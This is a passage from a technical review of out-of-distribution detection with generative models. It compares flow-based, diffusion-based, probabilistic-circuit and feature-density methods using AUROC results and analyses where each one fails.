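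The entropy identity explains why a factor of two is about right. Doubling the contrast doubles every deviation from the mean, which adds ln 2 nats of entropy per value if few pixels reach the limits of the brightness range. Over 3,072 values this is 2,129 nats, close to the 2,290-nat advantage that the original house numbers had under Glow.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues also manipulated the noise that images map to. In a Glow trained on clothing, typical noise lies at a distance of about √768, or 27.7, from the centre. They took the noise z of an OOD image and moved it to exactly that distance:

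z′ = √768 × z / |z|

Mapping z′ back to an image gave one much like the original. The flow can therefore generate recognisable OOD images from noise at a typical distance, and a detector that checks only the distance cannot detect them.

Each manipulation equalises only one number, so it doesn't necessarily defeat a detector that uses several. Moving z along a straight line towards the centre preserves its direction, and Zhang, Liu and colleagues argue that OOD images occupy particular directions in the noise space. An invertible map preserves the KL divergence between two distributions, so a difference between ordinary and OOD images must remain somewhere in the noise. Zhang, Liu and colleagues' main detector fits a normal distribution to the noise from a batch of inputs and measures its divergence from standard normal noise. They report an AUROC near 1 on batches for almost all problems,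 including the manipulated ones. They also adapted the detector to single inputs by splitting the noise vector into parts.

### Testing whether the noise looks like noise

*The Signal in the Noise* looks for such differences in a single image. Its detector, SITN, uses a continuous flow to turn an image of 3,072 values into 3,072 noise values. If the image is ordinary and the flow is accurate, these should look like independent draws from a standard normal distribution, so one image provides a large enough sample for a statistical test.

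SITN computes two statistics. The Anderson–Darling statistic measures how far the distribution of the values is from normal, with extra weight on the extremes. The other measures patterns among neighbouring values:

CV = standard deviation of the power spectrum / mean of the power spectrum

The power spectrum shows how strongly each spatial frequency is present. For independent noise, CV is 1 in theory, and a repeating pattern raises it. SITN then converts each statistic to a rank among held-out ordinary images and uses the higher rank as the OOD score, so an image stands out if it is unusual on either statistic. Rescaling the noise, as Zhang, Liu and colleagues did, leaves CV unchanged because it multiplies the numerator and denominator equally.

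All the scores in the table use continuous flows of the same design and the same image processing. The values are AUROCs.

| Training data → OOD data | Likelihood | Compression | WAIC | Typicality | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 → SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.790 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
| CIFAR-10 → CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.421 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN → CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.954 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
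| CelebA → CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.688 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA → SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.656 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

SITN is the only method that does clearly better than chance on all five. It also had the highest average AUROC over 19 kinds of artificial damage to CIFAR-10 images, at 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE and 0.59 for likelihood. On out-of-focus images, SITN reached 0.73 and likelihood only 0.26, which means that the blurred images usually had higher likelihoods than the undamaged ones. SITN's worst result was 0.60 for changes in contrast, where DoSE reached 0.70.

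In the two-cluster example, a test of this kind would treat the clusters equally without any labels, because the flow described earlier turns members of both into standard noise. Real flows do this imperfectly. *The Signal in the Noise* found that large patches of constant background remain visible in the noise, even for CIFAR-10 images, and that the Anderson–Darling statistic then flags ordinary photographs. One can set the overall false-alarm rate exactly from held-out images, but images of objects on plain backgrounds would probably be falsely flagged more often than others. Typicality and DoSE also flag such images, because the images have unusually high log-densities.

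### Adding more noise to less familiar images

Kim and Yoon's correction, SPEM, changes the input instead of the score. Noise raises an input's entropy and lowers its average log-density, so the method adds more of it to images that look unfamiliar. It compares features of the image, taken from a network already trained on ImageNet, with stored features of the training images. The highest cosine similarity is λ, and the noise has standard deviation

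0.4 × (1 − λ)

An image with a similarity of 0.95 receives noise of 0.02, and one with 0.7 receives 0.12. The flow then scores the noisy image as usual. The method assumes that the network's features already distinguish ordinary inputs from OOD ones.

SPEM had an AUROC of at least 0.92 on all ten dataset pairs, including those where the ratios failed. But λ alone, without any density model, did as well or better on nine of the ten. Kim and Yoon acknowledge this and say their comparison is between likelihood with and without the added noise.

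To test whether the flow contributes anything, they replaced λ with random values that separated the two groups only moderately (AUROC about 0.76). For SVHN against CIFAR-10, SPEM raised this to 0.816. The flow does add information, but this is a weak defence of the method. The same kind of flow without any added noise had an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair, so combining it with a mediocre similarity signal made detection much worse.

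SPEM matched or beat nearest-neighbour distance in the same feature space on seven of ten pairs. Nearest neighbours had a noticeable advantage only where the OOD images have lower entropy than the training images, which is the case the correction was meant to handle.

### Reconstruction error and sensitivity

A diffusion model can score an input without using a density. The score is the distance between the input and the model's reconstruction of it from a noisy copy. This assumes that the model reconstructs inputs similar to its training data more accurately than others. *DUO* (Javid, Shoushtari and González-Prelcic, 2026) shows that this assumption can fail, particularly for clustered data.

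In a simple case, half the data are at −4 and half at 4, and an OOD input is at 0. When noise with standard deviation s is added, the best possible denoiser predicts 4 tanh(4y/s²) from the noisy value y. With heavy noise, y is about equally likely to have come from either cluster, so the prediction is near 0, close to the OOD input's original value. The table gives the average squared error and the remaining uncertainty about the original value, measured as its average variance given y.

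| Noise s | Error, cluster member | Error, OOD input | Uncertainty, cluster member | Uncertainty, OOD input |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 12.7 | 2.8 | 12.7 | 13.2 |
| 4 | 7.2 | 6.3 | 7.2 | 9.7 |
| 1 | 0.0 | 12.9 | 0.0 | 3.1 |

At the two higher noise levels, reconstruction error is lower for the OOD input than for the data. The uncertainty is higher for the OOD input at every level, though only slightly at the highest noise level. Javid and colleagues prove a version of this for two parallel flat clusters with OOD inputs halfway between them.

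For the best possible denoiser, the uncertainty is proportional to how strongly the prediction responds to small changes in the noisy input. DUO measures this response in an intermediate layer of the network, because later layers may weaken it. It nudges the noisy input in 32 random directions, records how the layer's values change, and adds up the three largest components of the variation. The final score is

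γ × standardised reconstruction error + (1 − γ) × standardised sensitivity

DUO sets γ without OOD data. To pick the layer, it uses rotated and flipped training images in place of OOD inputs, so it assumes that real OOD inputs affect the network similarly.

Over 12 pairs of image collections, DUO had an average AUROC of 0.897. The next best of the 12 other methods, EigenScore, averaged 0.838 and took 9.5 seconds per image, compared with 0.28 for DUO. Using the diffusion model's likelihood gave an average AUROC of 0.584. DUO was nearly perfect when the training data was faces, but when it was CIFAR-100, DUO's AUROC was only 0.657 for detecting CIFAR-10 images and 0.544 for detecting faces. The theory doesn't identify which layer of a trained network carries the useful signal, so the case for DUO depends mainly on these tests.

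DUO and SITN share several dataset pairs, but their scores can't be compared across the two papers, because the same method can score very differently in each. For CIFAR-10 against SVHN, WAIC has an AUROC of 0.760 in Javid and colleagues' comparison and 0.332 in *The Signal in the Noise*. Image processing alone can make a large difference. *The Signal in the Noise* cites a diffusion-based detector whose AUROC for CIFAR-10 against faces was 0.999 when its developers enlarged the CIFAR-10 images, and 0.502 when they shrank the faces instead. Enlarging small images blurs them, and the detector was probably detecting the blur.

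### Comparing batches with a probabilistic circuit

A probabilistic circuit builds a complicated distribution from simple ones over single variables by repeatedly multiplying and averaging them. Each node in the circuit is itself a distribution over some of the variables. Bhumika K, Vidhya S and Krishnan (2026), in *A Probabilistic Circuit-Induced Pseudo-Metric for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, use the nodes' probabilities as a list of statistics. If L(x) is the list for input x, their distance is

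length of (average of L under the circuit − average of L over the batch)

The circuit's structure makes it possible to calculate the first average exactly and a threshold approximately, so the test needs no held-out data. It works only for discrete variables and applies to a whole batch.

On five tabular datasets, with one class as the training data and the others as OOD, the test had almost no power on single inputs. It flagged 4% of them at a nominal false-alarm rate of 5%. With batches of 10 it flagged 72%, and with batches of 100 it flagged 99%, compared with 54% for a test on the circuit's overall likelihood. (A separate comparison of node types in the same paper gives only 37% for batches of 10 with what seems to be the same choice of nodes, so the exact figures are uncertain.)

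Larger batches also expose the circuit's own errors. In batches of 1,000 ordinary inputs, the false-alarm rate was 18% on the tables and 82% on handwritten digits at full resolution. Bhumika K and colleagues attribute this to small modelling errors that add up over many nodes. Because the test checks whether a batch matches the circuit, with enough data it flags even ordinary inputs.

Like the typicality test on batches, this test will reject ordinary inputs that arrive in runs from a single cluster. It also cannot distinguish two distributions that have the same average at every node, even if they differ in other ways.

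### Densities on pretrained features

The last approach keeps likelihood scoring but applies it to the features of a trained network, called an encoder. Ding, Aleksandraus and colleagues (2025) argue in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations* that likelihood fails on pixels because pixel space groups images by colour, brightness and texture. In a good feature space, images of similar things lie together. They train a diffusion model on the features of ordinary images and follow its deterministic path to compute the log-density of a new image's features.

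Their main test uses ImageNet photographs as the training data and four OOD collections, including one of textures and one of plants. The table compares the average AUROC with that of two simpler scores on the same features: the distance to nearby training examples, and the residual, which is the part of the feature vector outside the training data's main directions of variation. All three encoders learned without labels.

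| Encoder | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion density |
|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.638 |
| DINO | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.872 |
| DINOv2 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.932 |

The choice of encoder matters far more than the choice of score. Moving from MAE to DINOv2 raises the diffusion density's AUROC by 0.29, while the three scores differ by at most 0.03 on any one encoder. On MAE features, all three scores rank the plant photographs as more familiar than ImageNet photographs, so using features doesn't guarantee that the reversal disappears. On DINOv2 features, the diffusion density has an AUROC of 0.993 on the plant photographs but only 0.860 on a collection chosen to be close to ImageNet. On that collection, a threshold that accepts 95% of in-distribution images also accepts 63% of the OOD ones.

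These results bring likelihood up to the level of its competitors, but they don't show that an accurate density works better than a distance. DINOv2's training set was also much larger than ImageNet and probably included images similar to the OOD ones. The test therefore measures how well the encoder separates kinds of images that may already have been in its training data.

If labels are available, Ding and colleagues score the features z by log p(z|c), where c is the class a classifier predicts. They report that this does better than most established methods. For well-separated clusters, conditioning on the class removes the log of the cluster's share of the data from the score. Clusters still differ in entropy, so a single threshold would still favour the tight ones. Subtracting each class's average score would remove this difference too.

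Järve and colleagues tried a harder pair of datasets, CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, on which likelihood from pixels is no better than chance. They trained a diffusion model on features from a standard image classifier, ResNet-18. The log-density had an AUROC of 0.869 with CIFAR-10 as the training data and 0.731 with CIFAR-100. The density of the noise that the features map to, without the volume term, did about as well (0.885 and 0.722).

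### What the encoder discards

A flow keeps all the information in an image because its map is invertible, but an encoder loses some of it. If ordinary and OOD inputs have the same distribution of encoder features, no score computed from those features can tell them apart better than chance, even if a person could do so easily.

Choi and colleagues give the extreme example of a classifier that can solve its task from the first pixel alone and learns to ignore the rest. It will be confident about any set of images whose first pixels look ordinary, even if all the other pixels are static. They conclude that a detector should model the whole input, independently of the task. Morningstar and colleagues similarly argue that training with labels may discard information that would reveal an OOD input, but they add that it may also highlight useful information.

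Discarding brightness and texture stops plain images from scoring as familiar, but it also hides faults that change only brightness or texture. Encoders are often trained to give similar features to randomly recoloured and cropped copies of the same picture. A camera whose colours slowly drift would produce images that such an encoder is trained to treat as equivalent to ordinary ones.

A detector on pixels tests whether the input came from the training distribution, while a detector on features tests whether the encoder's output did. The second test has an advantage on the benchmarks because most of their OOD collections differ from the training data in the objects they show, which the encoders represent well. If the system only has to classify objects, missing a colour drift may be harmless, since the features it relies on are still ordinary. If it has to report when the camera needs repair,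 it needs the colour information that the encoder discards.
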